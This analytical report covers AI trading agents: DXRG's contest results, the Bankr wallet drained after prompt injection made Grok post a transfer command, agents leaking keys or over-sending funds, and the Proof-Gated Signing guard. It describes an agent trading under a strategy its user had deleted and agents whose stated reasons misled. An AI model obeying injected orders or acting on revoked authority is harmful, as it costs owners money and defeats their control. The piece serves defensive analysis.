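DXRG meant the minimum rates for doing nothing as rough guidance for each level of the activity slider, but agents treated them as targets. As a result, the most active setting, level 5, no longer produced the most trading. Agents at that level traded in 8.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 12.9 per cent at level 4 and 10.7 per cent at level 3. Similarly, when the prompt allowed an agent to allocate "up to 33%" to a token, some agents aimed for exactly a third and traded at every opportunity to restore it. After DXRG replaced the minimum rates with comparisons in words, higher slider levels again produced more trading.

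This is awkward for mandate writers, because a number is usually clearer than an adjective. It is also a good reason to put actual limits in code, where 33 per cent can only be a maximum.

#### Trading by elapsed time

Some agents treated the time since their last trade as a reason to trade again. DXRG told them the five-minute interval had no meaning for the market and filtered the repeated observations from their memory. Barton and colleagues say the habit became less common in samples but give no figures. The waiting times in the prompt probably made the habit harder to remove, since agents had to count the intervals for one purpose and disregard them for another.

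All these diagnoses rely on the agents' written reasons, which can be misleading. In MEMEbench, a separate DXRG test, models received real market statistics with the token names swapped. They chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their explanations cited only market data. The number of sales and the amount invested are therefore more reliable evidence than the stated reasons.

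### How well users controlled their agents

DXRG kept the prompt and the model unchanged during the contest, so differences between agents came mainly from their users' settings and their own trading history. All five sliders changed the agents' behaviour in the intended direction. Agents at the lowest activity level traded in 2.8 per cent of decisions and those at the highest in 16.8 per cent. The trade-size slider had the clearest effect, with trades using about 2 per cent of the available ether at level 1 and about 95 per cent at level 5. The sliders for holding time and diversification had weaker effects because safety rules in the prompt affected the same decisions.

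The activity slider influenced trading on average, but it did not set a hard limit. According to the September follow-up, agents at the lowest activity level traded in 3.95 per cent of decisions when their users had written insistent strategies, against 1.51 per cent otherwise. Barton and colleagues regard this as evidence that the slider still held the agents back, but the first rate is more than two and a half times the second.

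DXRG's next system, DXAP, used the same five sliders, but written strategies routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider. DXAP's agents traded perpetuals (contracts that follow an asset's price and let traders borrow to enlarge their bets) on the exchange Hyperliquid between June and August 2026, mostly with simulated money. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The agent may have kept a copy in its memory. Deleting text from a prompt is therefore not a reliable way to revoke authority, unlike disabling a delegation in a contract.

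DXAP also allows a comparison between asking a model to be careful and limiting its losses mechanically. DXRG asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange liquidated their position. They did so in 45 per cent of entries but took positions of the same size. Agents that stated the distance were liquidated more often, in 5.8 per cent of cases compared with 1.2 per cent for those that didn't, probably because agents with riskier plans were more likely to do the calculation.

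The mechanical alternative was a pair of standing orders to close each position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain. When Barton and colleagues applied these rules to the recorded positions, the result improved by an average of 0.39 percentage points per position, mostly by avoiding a few very large losses. The strategy still lost money overall, so such a limit reduces a bad trader's losses but doesn't make it profitable. Ordinary errors can also stop the limit from working. In one 48-hour period, an error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

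#### Did clearer instructions make users richer?

According to the April paper, users who specified exit conditions or changes to parameters made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked their agent to outperform or pick winners. The September follow-up gives the same figure but compares those users with the median instead, and does not explain the change.

Among 87 owners who used only the sliders and the strategy form, and never chatted, 41 per cent made a profit. The margin of error for such a small group is about ten percentage points either way, but the rate is still well above the 16.2 per cent for all vaults.

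DXRG did not assign users to forms or conversation at random, as Barton and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison doesn't establish that forms are better. People who know in advance when they want to sell may be better traders. The 87 owners were also the most successful of the active groups that DXRG compared, and the best of several groups tends to look good partly by luck. Precise instructions are worth recommending because someone can check whether the agent followed them, but the evidence that they increase profits is weaker.

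### Herding

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Purchases peaked at 441 in a minute. The agents did not communicate, but they saw the same market data, and every purchase increased the trading volume and price that the next agents saw. Of 908 vaults that bought on launch day, 82 still held the token when DXRG measured the results. Of these, 89 per cent had a loss, and the average result was −20.1 per cent. These results exclude the other 826 vaults, some of which may have sold at a profit to vaults that bought later.

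The limits on individual vaults could not prevent this. Suppose each purchase raises a token's price by 1 per cent and every vault tolerates slippage of 2 per cent. Each trade passes the check, but after 100 purchases the price has risen by a factor of

1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

A slippage limit compares the price with its level when the agent decides to trade, so it does not block a purchase after other vaults have driven the price up over the previous hour. DXRG initially capped each purchase of a newly launched token at 0.01 ether, then raised the cap gradually and removed it after 50 minutes. This made purchases smaller but did not limit how many vaults could buy. To limit crowding, DXRG would have needed a cap on all vaults' combined purchases of a token, or different decision times for different agents.

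Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 sell cascades, in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. This count is not persuasive evidence of herding, because the agents took 300,000 actions in 21 days, or about 100 every ten minutes. If half were sales, each of 12 tokens would average about four sales every ten minutes, rising to about 12 once only four tokens were left. Ten sales in ten minutes would by then have been normal. The largest exit is more convincing, with 438 sales of a token called POOPCOIN at a median interval of 9.5 seconds.

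The agents' portfolios also became more alike. DXRG divided the number of tokens two vaults had in common by the number held by at least one of them, and the average rose from 0.304 to 0.473. Some increase was to be expected because the contest kept eliminating tokens, leaving agents fewer to choose from.

Against this, Barton and colleagues point out that 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents both bought and sold the traded token. They infer that different settings and holdings can produce different behaviour from one model. That is surely true, but the figure does not show that buying and selling were balanced, because a period with 400 purchases and one sale counts as two-sided.

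#### How much of this was due to the shared model?

Human traders also follow crowds, and DXRG did not run the contest with several models for comparison. Barton and colleagues say only that the shared model, prompt and market data probably amplified the herding.

There is better evidence about the shared data. DXAP's agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three most heavily traded. They opened 290 positions in assets ranked third among the risers, which were on the list, but only 160 in those ranked fourth, which were not. A statistical comparison at this cutoff gave a ratio of 1.75, with a plausible range from 1.49 to 2.06. The assets on either side were otherwise similar, so the list seems to have caused most of the difference. An operator can therefore influence a whole fleet of agents, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing what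 a list includes.

The model's role is less certain. In another test, DXRG gave models the same trading scenario three times and asked them to choose a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35 per cent of scenarios, while two newer Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95 per cent. Agents running the same model can therefore choose differently given the same information, at least when they have many assets to choose from. Running different models might reduce herding, but giving them all the same list would undo some of the benefit.

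### What 99.9 per cent settlement success means

The 99.9 per cent settlement success rate in the April paper covers only trades that had passed DXRG's policy checks and that its servers had submitted to the blockchain.

Suppose the agents produce 1,000 orders to buy or sell. The servers reject 200 because they are malformed or exceed a limit, submit the other 800, and 799 of them execute. The success rate is

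799 / 800 ≈ 99.9 per cent,

although only 79.9 per cent of the orders led to a trade. The real number of rejected orders may have been much smaller. Barton and colleagues count these separately but give no total, so the success rate shows neither how often the model made invalid proposals nor how much work the checks did.

The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the trades. If an agent sells because of an invented rule, or buys FEET at the peak of the rush, the trade counts as a success as long as the transaction executes. All 799 trades in the example could lose money without lowering the rate. The rate is still useful to engineers, because a high value means the servers rarely submitted transactions that the blockchain then rejected. The September follow-up describes the figure as internal and from a single source.

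### What users gained and lost

The April paper compares the profits of different groups but gives no overall result. The follow-up, five months later, reports a median return of 0.492, so half the vaults ended with less than about 49 per cent of what their users had put in. In total, users deposited 4,984 ether and withdrew 4,589, or 92 per cent.

These numbers differ because the median counts every vault equally, while the total depends mostly on large ones. If nine users with 1 ether each get back 0.49 and a tenth user gets back all of their 50 ether, the median return is 0.49 and the users together recover 92 per cent. Some of the withdrawn ether may also never have been invested. The 92 per cent figure therefore greatly overstates how well the typical user did.

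Trading fees probably explain a large part of the combined shortfall of 395 ether. At 2.3 per cent, fees on $20 million in trades came to about $460,000, or roughly 220 ether at the price on the morning of Aave's liquidations. Fees do not explain the typical vault's loss as well. Total trading was only about twice the value of the deposits, so fees averaged between 4 and 5 per cent of a deposit. Unless the typical vault traded far more than twice its deposit, most of its loss must have come from falling token prices.

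The loss reflects more than the model's skill. Only agents could trade, so one vault's profit in ether had to come from other vaults or from supplied liquidity. After fees, the vaults as a group were likely to lose however well the agents traded. DXRG reports no comparison with vaults that traded at random, which could have shown whether the model's choices helped. Its launch plan let users assign ether to their preferred tokens before trading began, so some losses may reflect human choices.

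Users' incentives further complicate the results. MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026) reports that participants could claim up to 75 million tokens at the end, or 7.5 per cent of one token's supply. Trading volume determined 80 per cent of each vault's share, so a user might have accepted losses from heavy trading to claim more tokens. Barton and colleagues do not say whether their median return includes the value of these claims.

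No outside researcher seems to have published a count of users' gains and losses, although the data is public. Base records deposits, trades and withdrawals, and DXRG publishes a dashboard of them on the data platform Dune. MEXC's review gives no such count, and it attributes over 36,000 agents to the contest, which is about the number in an earlier DXRG simulation with play money. In the operator's favour, the follow-up reports unflattering results and lists three earlier findings that DXRG has retracted.

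Results from other markets offer little evidence that the agents were good traders held back by bad rules. In a one-week comparison, 15 per cent of DXAP's agents were in profit, against 53 per cent of a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid accounts, even though the agents' simulation left out slippage costs. However, the sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a study done without DXRG's involvement, tested six models trading shares and found that a simple rule of following price trends earned more than any of the agents. The models had no special information, so an agent with better data might still be profitable. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (2026) examined 2,627 positions in another trading system, 483 of them with real orders, and measured whether agents followed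 risk rules separately from how much they earned. DX Terminal Pro's users needed both measurements because an agent could stay within every vault limit and still lose half their money.

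## Bankr, a trading assistant that took orders from another AI

Bankr is a trading assistant whose users tell a language model in plain words to swap, send or launch tokens, often in public posts on the social network X. DX Terminal Pro's agents could lose money only through trades, because their keys did not let them send a vault's tokens to a stranger, but Bankr's agent could send tokens to strangers. On 4 May 2026, it sent a thief 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $174,000, on an order from Grok, the chatbot that the AI company xAI runs on X.

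Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one on Base for every X account that interacts with it. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr's team as saying that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, said that no one at xAI administered the wallet. Bankr therefore took instructions for the wallet from an account on which a language model answered anyone who wrote to it.

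### Two separate losses

The thief used prompt injection against Grok. A language model receives its operator's instructions and outside material as a single stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey. Anyone who can give the model text can therefore try to give it orders. Grok published a reply telling Bankr to send the tokens. Bankr treated the reply as a command, signed the transfer and submitted it to the blockchain.

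The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, and Bankr's team confirmed that prompt injection caused it. The exact prompt used on Grok is less certain. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) relied on other users' posts because the original message was no longer online. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) and the AI Incident Database also list the theft, but they add little independent evidence because the OECD summary is AI-generated and the database entry links to two press reports.

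Estimates of the loss range from $150,000 to $200,000, depending on the price used for DRB. The thief quickly sold the tokens and probably received less than the market price, because such a large sale would push down the price of a small token.

0xDeployer said about 80 per cent of the funds came back. *Agentic DeFi security*, by the smart contract auditing firm Zealynx, gives 80 to 88 per cent. At the $174,000 valuation, between $21,000 and $35,000 was still missing. Some reports described this remainder as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, called the incident theft. It said the thief offered to return the money only after the community had obtained his personal details, which is hard to reconcile with a bounty. Bankr left the remainder for discussion with the DRB community, and none of the reports mentions a payment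 from Bankr to cover it.

On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had accessed 14 wallets. Bankr stopped all swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to refund every loss. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* (2026), from the news site Yellow, treats this as a second incident, which is clearly right, although some reports of it included details from the first.

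| | 4 May | 19 May |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | One, tied to Grok's X account | 14 users' wallets |
| Stolen assets | 3 billion DRB | Ether and other tokens |
| Reported loss | $150,000–200,000 | $150,000–440,000 |
| Cause | Prompt injection through Grok, confirmed by Bankr | Unconfirmed |
| Repayment | The thief returned about 80 per cent | Bankr promised full refunds |

Estimates of the second loss range from $150,000 to $440,000, partly because the highest figure may include money the attacker got elsewhere. SlowMist, a blockchain security firm, lists the loss as $440,000 in its database of attacks, but according to Yellow's article, this is roughly what three addresses linked to the attacker held. The Merkle (2026) reports a loss of at least $170,000. The lowest figure is probably too low, because Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) mentions users who said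 they had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet.

According to SlowMist's entry, Bankr pledged to pay the refunds from its treasury. The reports appeared within days of the breach and do not show whether users received the money.

#### Who blamed Grok for the second loss?

Most reports blamed the second loss on the link between Grok and Bankr as well, but there is little evidence for this. Yu Xian, SlowMist's founder, wrote on 20 May that the attack appeared to target Grok and Bankr's bot. His post, which The Merkle reproduces, cites a reply from Bankr's X account.

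But Bankr's agent answers users itself. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) describes it telling one user that their balances were already zero. A language model may therefore have written the explanation that Yu Xian quoted. The Merkle then presented that explanation as his analysis, and SlowMist's database states it as the cause, so these sources may all be repeating a chatbot's guess.

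There are also reasons to doubt the explanation. In its account of the first theft, Bankr said that each X account controls only its own wallet, so Grok's posts controlled only Grok's. Emptying 14 other people's wallets in the same way would have required another flaw. Bankr had also strengthened its block on Grok by the time those wallets were emptied.

Stolen private keys are a plausible alternative explanation. Austen Allred, an entrepreneur who lost ether, saw no sign that anyone else had logged into his Bankr account. Bankr told victims to abandon their wallets, create new ones on a clean device and check their computers for malware. That is the right advice for someone with a stolen key, but a company that did not yet know the cause would sensibly give it too. Without a published investigation, only the first loss is good evidence about agents taking orders from other agents.

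### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its authority to do something for them that they aren't authorized to do themselves. Suppose a printing service can read every file on a company's server, and an employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the service to print it. If the service checks only its own permission to read the file, the employee gets the salaries without breaking into anything.

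On 4 May, Bankr was the deputy, because it could obtain a signature for Grok's wallet and the thief could not. A sentence from the right account was enough, so the thief didn't need to steal a key or find a bug in a smart contract. Bankr's team stressed that it did not hold the wallet's keys. This may matter for liability, but Bankr could still get the transfer signed.

Grok was also a deputy, though perhaps an unwitting one. Its ability to post on X gave it authority over money because Bankr interpreted its posts as payment orders. CryptoSlate points out that a model doing ordinary work, such as reformatting a user's text, can still cause a payment if another program gives its output too much authority.

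According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankr ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. The developers left this block out when they rewrote the agent, and added a stricter one after the theft. Zealynx instead says that the thief got around the block. It also reports an earlier theft from the same wallet in March 2025, which the other reports do not confirm. 0xDeployer's explanation seems more reliable because he had access to the code and the admission reflects badly on his own company.

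The restored block also covers only one chatbot. Any other chatbot that answers strangers on X and has a Bankr wallet could be used in the same way. Bankr would have to identify and block each one, whereas a rule that no public reply can move money would protect them all.

### The check that was missing

Bankr relied on which X account had posted the command instead of making a full delegation check. A post from a person's account is some evidence of what the owner wants, although someone may have stolen the password. But strangers constantly influence what Grok posts, so a command from its account is almost no evidence of what its owner wants.

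Bankr had no proof that the wallet's owner had asked for this transfer. The proof could be a message signed with the owner's key, stating the token, amount, recipient and expiry time, with a single-use number as in ERC-8196. Grok would have to have no access to the key. If Grok's messages were signed automatically, the signature would show only that Grok had written them.

An assistant is of little use if its owner has to sign every transfer. The owner could instead sign one grant in advance, such as permission to transfer up to $100 a day to three named addresses. The assistant would then have to show that each transfer was within the grant, as a chained delegation does in the proposed Ethereum standards. A transfer of 3 billion DRB to an unknown address would have failed this test, no matter who posted the command or how convincing it was.

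It is unclear who could have signed such a grant for Grok's wallet, because Bankr created the wallet automatically and nobody at xAI administered it. If a wallet has no responsible owner, the safest default is to refuse all outgoing transfers until someone claims it.

Zealynx says that before the theft, the wallet also gained the right to make transfers without its owner's signature. This is a second failure of delegation. At ENS, neither karpatkey nor an outsider could widen karpatkey's permissions. If Bankr had required the owner's consent for new permissions, the thief would probably have failed even with Grok's help.

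After the theft, Bankr recommended several controls. Owners can restrict the internet addresses from which software may use their API key (a code that lets software give Bankr commands), limit what each key can do, or disable commands from X replies. The first two were not new, since a copy of Bankr's developer instructions saved on 8 April already describes address restrictions and read-only keys. They also apply only to API keys, and the thief's command came through a public reply. Disabling commands from X replies would have stopped it, but only if someone had been responsible for Grok's wallet and had changed the setting.

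### A published key and a mistaken tip

Two other agents lost money in February 2026 without an attack like the one on Grok. Owockibot, an AI agent with its own wallet, published the wallet's keys and reportedly lost about $2,100. Once the keys were public, anyone could use them to sign transactions without deceiving the agent, so even a perfect filter on its incoming messages could not have protected the wallet.

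The other agent was a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that on 22 February the bot tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it had. The bot said this was worth about $250,000, but that figure deserves some caution because an OpenAI employee had started the bot with $50,000 only days before. Its instructions included "make no mistakes", which shows that an instruction in a prompt offers little protection.

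In this case, the bot was clearly authorized to send tips and decided to send one, so a check of the sender's identity would have passed. The error was in the amount, and proof that the owner had approved this particular transfer would have helped only if the approval specified the amount.

The owner could not expect compensation either. Finder compared the terms of five trading platforms that now offer AI agents to ordinary customers, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The American scheme that protects brokerage accounts pays when a broker fails and assets go missing, but not when a customer's agent makes an unwanted trade. Bankr's promise to refund its users was more generous than these platforms' terms.

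### Treating the model as an untrusted component

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, so that the rest of the system remains safe when the model is wrong. Whatever the model writes is then a request that other software may refuse. CryptoSlate and Zealynx apply much the same principle to crypto wallets. Protections that follow from it include limits enforced outside the model, keys that the model cannot read, and approval by the owner in a separate application.

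| Protection | Grok's wallet | Owockibot | Lobstar Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on amounts and recipients | Would have blocked the transfer | Useful only if the wallet's own code enforces them | An amount limit would have blocked the transfer |
| Keys the model cannot read | No effect | Would have prevented the loss | No effect |
| Owner's approval | Would have blocked the transfer, given an attentive owner | No effect if the published key is sufficient | Would probably have caught the error |

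#### Limits outside the model

Bankr's undated help page, *Protecting Your Account*, lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. With these limits, a thief would have needed 348 days to take $174,000 from Grok's wallet, so the transfer on 4 May would have been blocked. Bankr may have introduced the limits later, set them higher for this wallet or valued DRB incorrectly. A dollar limit on an obscure token works reliably only if the price used to convert it is accurate.

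The daily limit works a little better than the refilling budgets in the Roles Modifier. Each time Bankr checks the limit, it adds up the transfers of the previous 24 hours, so nobody can spend the full amount just before a refill and again just after. An attacker with 60 hours could spend the full amount three times, compared with four in the ENS example.

Bankr also offers a list of permitted recipients, with a waiting period, but it is off by default, which is understandable because people use the product to pay strangers. The list would have stopped the thief on 4 May but would have been awkward for Lobstar Wilde, whose tips went to people it had never paid before. A small limit is better protection for tips. A $500 limit would have blocked the bot's attempt to send $250,000.

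Where the limit is enforced matters for Owockibot, because someone with the private key can bypass a limit on Bankr's servers or in the agent's own software. A smart account's rules still restrict what someone can do with a stolen session key. If the 14 wallets lost money through stolen keys, Bankr's limits might not have helped their owners either.

#### Isolated keys and separate approval

A separate signing service would have completely prevented Owockibot's loss, because a model cannot publish a key it has never had access to. It would not have prevented the loss from Grok's wallet, because the thief got a valid signature without the key, or Lobstar Wilde's loss, because the bot itself requested the payment.

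If isolation fails, the owner can limit the damage by keeping little money in the agent's wallet. Bankr's developer instructions recommend a separate account for each autonomous agent, so that a compromised key exposes only that account. This is crude, but it limits losses from deception, leaked keys and mistakes.

With separate approval, the agent drafts a transaction and the owner confirms it elsewhere after seeing the recipient and the amount. Someone who had intended to tip a stranger a few dollars would very likely have noticed a request to send $250,000. Requiring approval only above a threshold, say $100, would keep the requests rare enough for the owner to read them. CryptoSlate recommends confirming every action that moves money, which is safer in principle but brings back the problem of owners growing tired of approving requests.

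An automated guard could also examine the transaction. Blockaid, a security company, had announced real-time checks of Bankr's transactions and tokens before the first theft, but it's unclear from the reports whether it examined the DRB transfer. A guard that looks for malicious contracts or fake tokens could easily miss this transfer, because DRB was a real token and sending tokens to a new address is normal. Some newer guards, such as Proof-Gated Signing, are designed for cases where the agent has already been deceived.

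### The case for more reliable models

Even with spending limits, the model's quality matters because the owner depends on its judgement below the limit. A deceived agent with a daily limit of $500 can lose $500 every day. An attack that works on one user's agent may work on many, so a model that resisted it would protect all of them. If the attack worked on 10,000 such wallets at once, the thief could take $5 million in a day without exceeding any user's limit.

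Strict rules also make an assistant less useful. If it can pay only listed recipients, it cannot tip strangers or pay a new supplier. A more reliable model makes such payments less dangerous to allow. It may also catch errors that are hard to prevent with rules, for example by prompting the owner to confirm a tip of the entire balance.

How much reliability helps depends on whether someone is trying to make the model fail. Suppose a model makes a serious error in 1 per cent of payments, and its developers reduce this to 0.1 per cent. An owner who makes 300 payments a year can then expect 0.3 serious errors instead of three. An attacker, however, can keep trying. If the improved model falls for 0.1 per cent of malicious messages and each attempt is independent, 3,000 attempts succeed at least once with a probability of

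1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Sending 3,000 messages on a public network costs little. The problem is worse in practice because real attempts are not independent, and the attacker learns from each refusal. An operator can block accounts that keep trying, but this protection is again outside the model.

According to Zealynx's summary, *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (March 2025) found that defences written into a prompt did not stop manipulated context from causing transfers. Newer models may resist such manipulation better, and training a model to resist it is different from adding a warning to its prompt. But an owner can't verify a model's resistance in advance, as they can a contract's limit.

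It is also unclear what a more robust Grok should have done. A chatbot can't identify every program that reads its posts and might treat them as orders. Grok could refuse to write anything resembling a payment instruction, but then it could not explain to a user how to make a payment. Bankr was in a much better position to prevent the loss, because it could identify the message as one that would move money. With better judgement, Bankr's own model might have treated an order to send 3 billion tokens to a new address as suspicious.

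An owner should therefore set the limit at an amount they could afford to lose if the model failed on every attempt, and choose the most reliable model to make such losses rare. Lobstar Wilde's owner would have needed only the limit. A platform like Bankr, which has promised to refund its users, should consider how much all their agents could lose on the same day.

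## Proof-Gated Signing, a check on the transaction that executes

Proof-Gated Signing (PGS) is designed to protect a smart account whose AI agent may already have been deceived. It checks the transactions the agent proposes and ignores the agent's reasons, so it treats hijacked and careless agents the same way. An independent researcher described PGS in a September 2026 preprint and tested it on a private test blockchain.

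The preprint addresses a weakness that most existing guards share. Allowlists, simulations and reviewing models (language models that approve or refuse a proposed transaction) all judge a transaction before it executes. *ChainClaw* (2026), a design for on-chain agents, combines such checks. Before anything reaches the blockchain, it simulates every action, applies fixed rules to the outcome, has a language model assess the doubtful cases and shows the user a report. The signing service that Alqithami recommends for autonomous agents also verifies a record of the policy decision before signing. Neither design controls the state of the blockchain when the transaction executes.

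### State drift

Suppose a treasury's agent tries to spend 10,000 USDC on a token whose contract keeps 1 per cent of every transfer as a fee, which the token's owner can change. A guard simulates the purchase, finds that the treasury would receive tokens worth $9,900, and approves the transaction. While the signed transaction waits in the public queue, the owner raises the fee to 90 per cent. The treasury then pays 10,000 USDC for tokens worth $1,000, even though the guard approved this exact transaction and the simulation was correct when it ran.

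This is state drift. An attacker can cause it by changing a token's settings, upgrading a contract or trading just before the victim. It also happens without an attack, because prices move all the time.

ScamSniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes a real theft of this kind, from a person rather than an agent. A phishing site offered a small payment, and the victim's wallet simulated the claim and showed a tiny gain. The site's operators then changed the contract. About 30 seconds later, the victim signed and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. ScamSniffer recommends that wallets refresh their simulations, and a fresh one at the moment of signing would have revealed this theft. However, a more careful thief could wait to change the contract until the signed transaction appears in the queue of pending transactions.

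Security engineers call the general problem "time of check to time of use". Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied it in ordinary AI agents, for example when a file changes after an agent checks it but before the agent uses it. They built a test with 66 tasks and combined three countermeasures, including one that merges the check and the use into a single tool. The share of executed runs with the flaw fell only from 12 to 8 per cent. A blockchain permits a much better remedy, because a contract can check the result inside the transaction and cancel the whole transaction if the result is wrong. No one can change the chain between that check and the transaction's completion.

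### How the guard works

PGS handles a proposed transaction in five steps:

1. It simulates the transaction on the blockchain's current state.
2. It measures the effects on the wallet, such as changes in its balances, payments to others, approvals that remain afterwards and changes of ownership.
3. It tests these effects against the owner's policy, for every price within a margin of error.
4. It derives post-conditions and proves that any execution which meets them also satisfies the policy.
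5. The smart account executes the transaction, compares the result with the post-conditions, and reverts everything if one of them fails.

The third and fourth steps use an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of equations and inequalities has a solution. The guard uses it to search for prices at which the transaction would break the policy. If the solver shows there are none, the transaction passes.

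The policy on value is

L ≤ sV + f,

where L is the wallet's loss (the value of what leaves it minus the value of what it receives), V is the value of what leaves, s is the fraction of V that the owner accepts as a cost, and f is a small fixed allowance in dollars. Without f, the guard might refuse small transactions because of trivial costs. An oracle supplies the prices, and the guard assumes that each true price may lie up to a fraction β above or below the oracle's.

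Many small losses can each satisfy this rule, so the owner also sets a session budget:

W + L ≤ Wmax.

W is the wallet's loss so far in the session, and Wmax is the most it may lose before the session ends. Unlike the allowances in the ENS example, this budget counts losses rather than spending.

Three other rules don't depend on prices. The guard blocks any transaction that would send value to an ordinary account that is not on a list, leave an untrusted contract with permission to take tokens later, or change the wallet's ownership. PGS therefore still needs a short allowlist.

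#### A swap of 10,000 USDC

Suppose s is 3 per cent, f is $25 and β is 0.5 per cent. The agent proposes to sell 10,000 USDC for WETH at an oracle price of $2,500. In the simulation, the wallet receives 3.98 WETH, worth $9,950, so the expected cost is $50.

The owner also sets a tolerance, τ, for how much worse than the simulation the result may be. With τ at 1 per cent, the wallet must receive at least

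3.98 × 0.99 = 3.9402 WETH.

The guard now considers the worst case that this minimum allows, in which USDC is worth 0.5 per cent more than the oracle says and WETH 0.5 per cent less:

- Value leaving the wallet: 10,000 × 1.005 = $10,050.
- Value received: 3.9402 × $2,500 × 0.995 ≈ $9,801.
- Loss: L ≈ $249.
- Limit: sV + f = 0.03 × $10,050 + $25 ≈ $327.

The loss is within the limit, so the guard signs. If another trader then moves the price and the swap would bring in only 3.9 WETH, the wallet reverts the swap and the treasury loses only the transaction fee. If the simulation had shown 3.8 WETH, the guard would have refused to sign, because the loss would have been $500 even at the oracle's prices.

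A swap's own minimum output would give the same protection here if it were well chosen, but the agent chooses it, and a deceived agent may set it to zero. The minimum also covers only the token being bought, so it does not limit a second transfer that an attacker hides in the same batch of calls. PGS limits the change in every asset it tracks. Because it adds its own limit, PGS can also let a harmless swap with a minimum of zero go ahead.

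### What the theorem guarantees and assumes

The theorem states that an execution satisfies the policy if it meets the post-conditions and the true prices lie within the band. This holds no matter how the chain has changed since the simulation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the transaction will execute, so an attacker can make the agent's trades fail and waste its fees.

The arithmetic above is enough to find the worst case for this policy, because the loss is linear in each price and so is always largest at the ends of the price bands. The paper lists policies with correlated prices as future work and says that those need the solver.

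The assumptions matter more in practice. The guarantee fails if the oracle is wrong by more than the band. Suppose WETH has fallen to $2,300 and the oracle still reports $2,500. A dishonest exchange that offers 3.98 WETH for 10,000 USDC would pass the check, and the treasury could lose about $940, nearly three times the limit.

The agent must also be unable to sign anything outside the guard. An ERC-4337 account could enforce this by accepting only guarded transactions, but this part is not built yet.

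Third, PGS assumes that its final check reads accurate numbers. In *EIP-7906*, a draft proposal to build post-conditions into Ethereum itself, Forshtat, Nacson and colleagues (2025) warn that a transaction can move an oracle's price or upgrade a contract before the final check reads it. They recommend that the check use values fixed at signing. PGS does this with its minimum amounts, but it still has to read the wallet's balances from the token contracts, so a tracked token whose contract misreports balances could defeat the check.

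### Tests on 260 scenarios

The author wrote 140 harmful scenarios in 14 families and 120 benign ones in 12. Scripts played both the agent and the attacker. The test measured harm by the attackers' balances rather than by the policy, so a guard could not score well merely by following its own rules.

| Defence | Harmful scenarios prevented (of 140) | Benign scenarios passed (of 120) | Attackers' total gain |
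|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 120 | $12.18 million |
| Static allowlist | 100 (71.4%) | 100 (83.3%) | $558,000 |
| Simulation and policy check only | 81 (57.9%) | 117 (97.5%) | $855,000 |
| PGS without checks on what payees receive | 121 (86.4%) | 117 (97.5%) | $80,000 |
| PGS | 131 (93.6%) | 117 (97.5%) | $42,000 |

Fifty of the harmful scenarios involved state drift. Simulation alone missed all of them, and the allowlist missed 40. With PGS, none produced a profit for the attacker. The wallet reverted 40 of these transactions, including sandwich attacks, sudden fee increases and a malicious contract upgrade.

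In the other ten, the attacker could read the post-conditions in the public queue and trade exactly as far as they allowed. Without a guard, this attacker made between $13,300 and $32,300 per scenario. With a 1 per cent tolerance, the exchange's 0.3 per cent fee on each of the attacker's two trades made any attack unprofitable, and the agent's swaps went through. That result depends on trade size and market depth. In general, such an attacker can take up to about τ of what the wallet should receive, or roughly $100 in the swap above. A wider tolerance makes fewer trades fail but lets attackers take more.

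The checks on payees account for ten scenarios, in which the agent sent the right amount but the payee received only 10 to 70 per cent of it and the attacker took the rest. The wallet's balance changed exactly as the simulation predicted, so only a check on the payee's balance could detect the theft. These scenarios also exposed a flaw in the first version, which the author then fixed.

#### Why the percentages depend on the test suite

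Outside the 50 drift scenarios, PGS and simulation alone each prevented 81 of 90 attacks. The whole difference between their overall rates, 93.6 and 57.9 per cent, therefore comes from the drift attacks, and its size depends on how many the author chose to include. With five drift attacks instead of 50, simulation alone would have prevented 85 per cent and PGS about 91.

The allowlist's score is just as sensitive to how the scenarios were set up. The allowlist stopped the malicious upgrade and the slow losses only because the exchanges in those scenarios were not on its list. If the attackers had used listed exchanges, it would have prevented 80 attacks instead of 100, about as many as simulation. It also refused every legitimate swap on an unlisted exchange.

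The author says that the suite is not an independent benchmark and that 93.6 per cent is not an estimate of real-world protection. The exchanges were simplified, their oracle never changed, and nobody replayed past thefts on a copy of the real Ethereum network. A second run of all 1,300 tests gave identical results, but this shows only that the software is deterministic. An independent audit before publication found errors, including a false claim in the draft that drift explained all of simulation's failures. The audit makes the reported figures more credible, but it can't replace a test with attacks written by someone who has never seen the guard.

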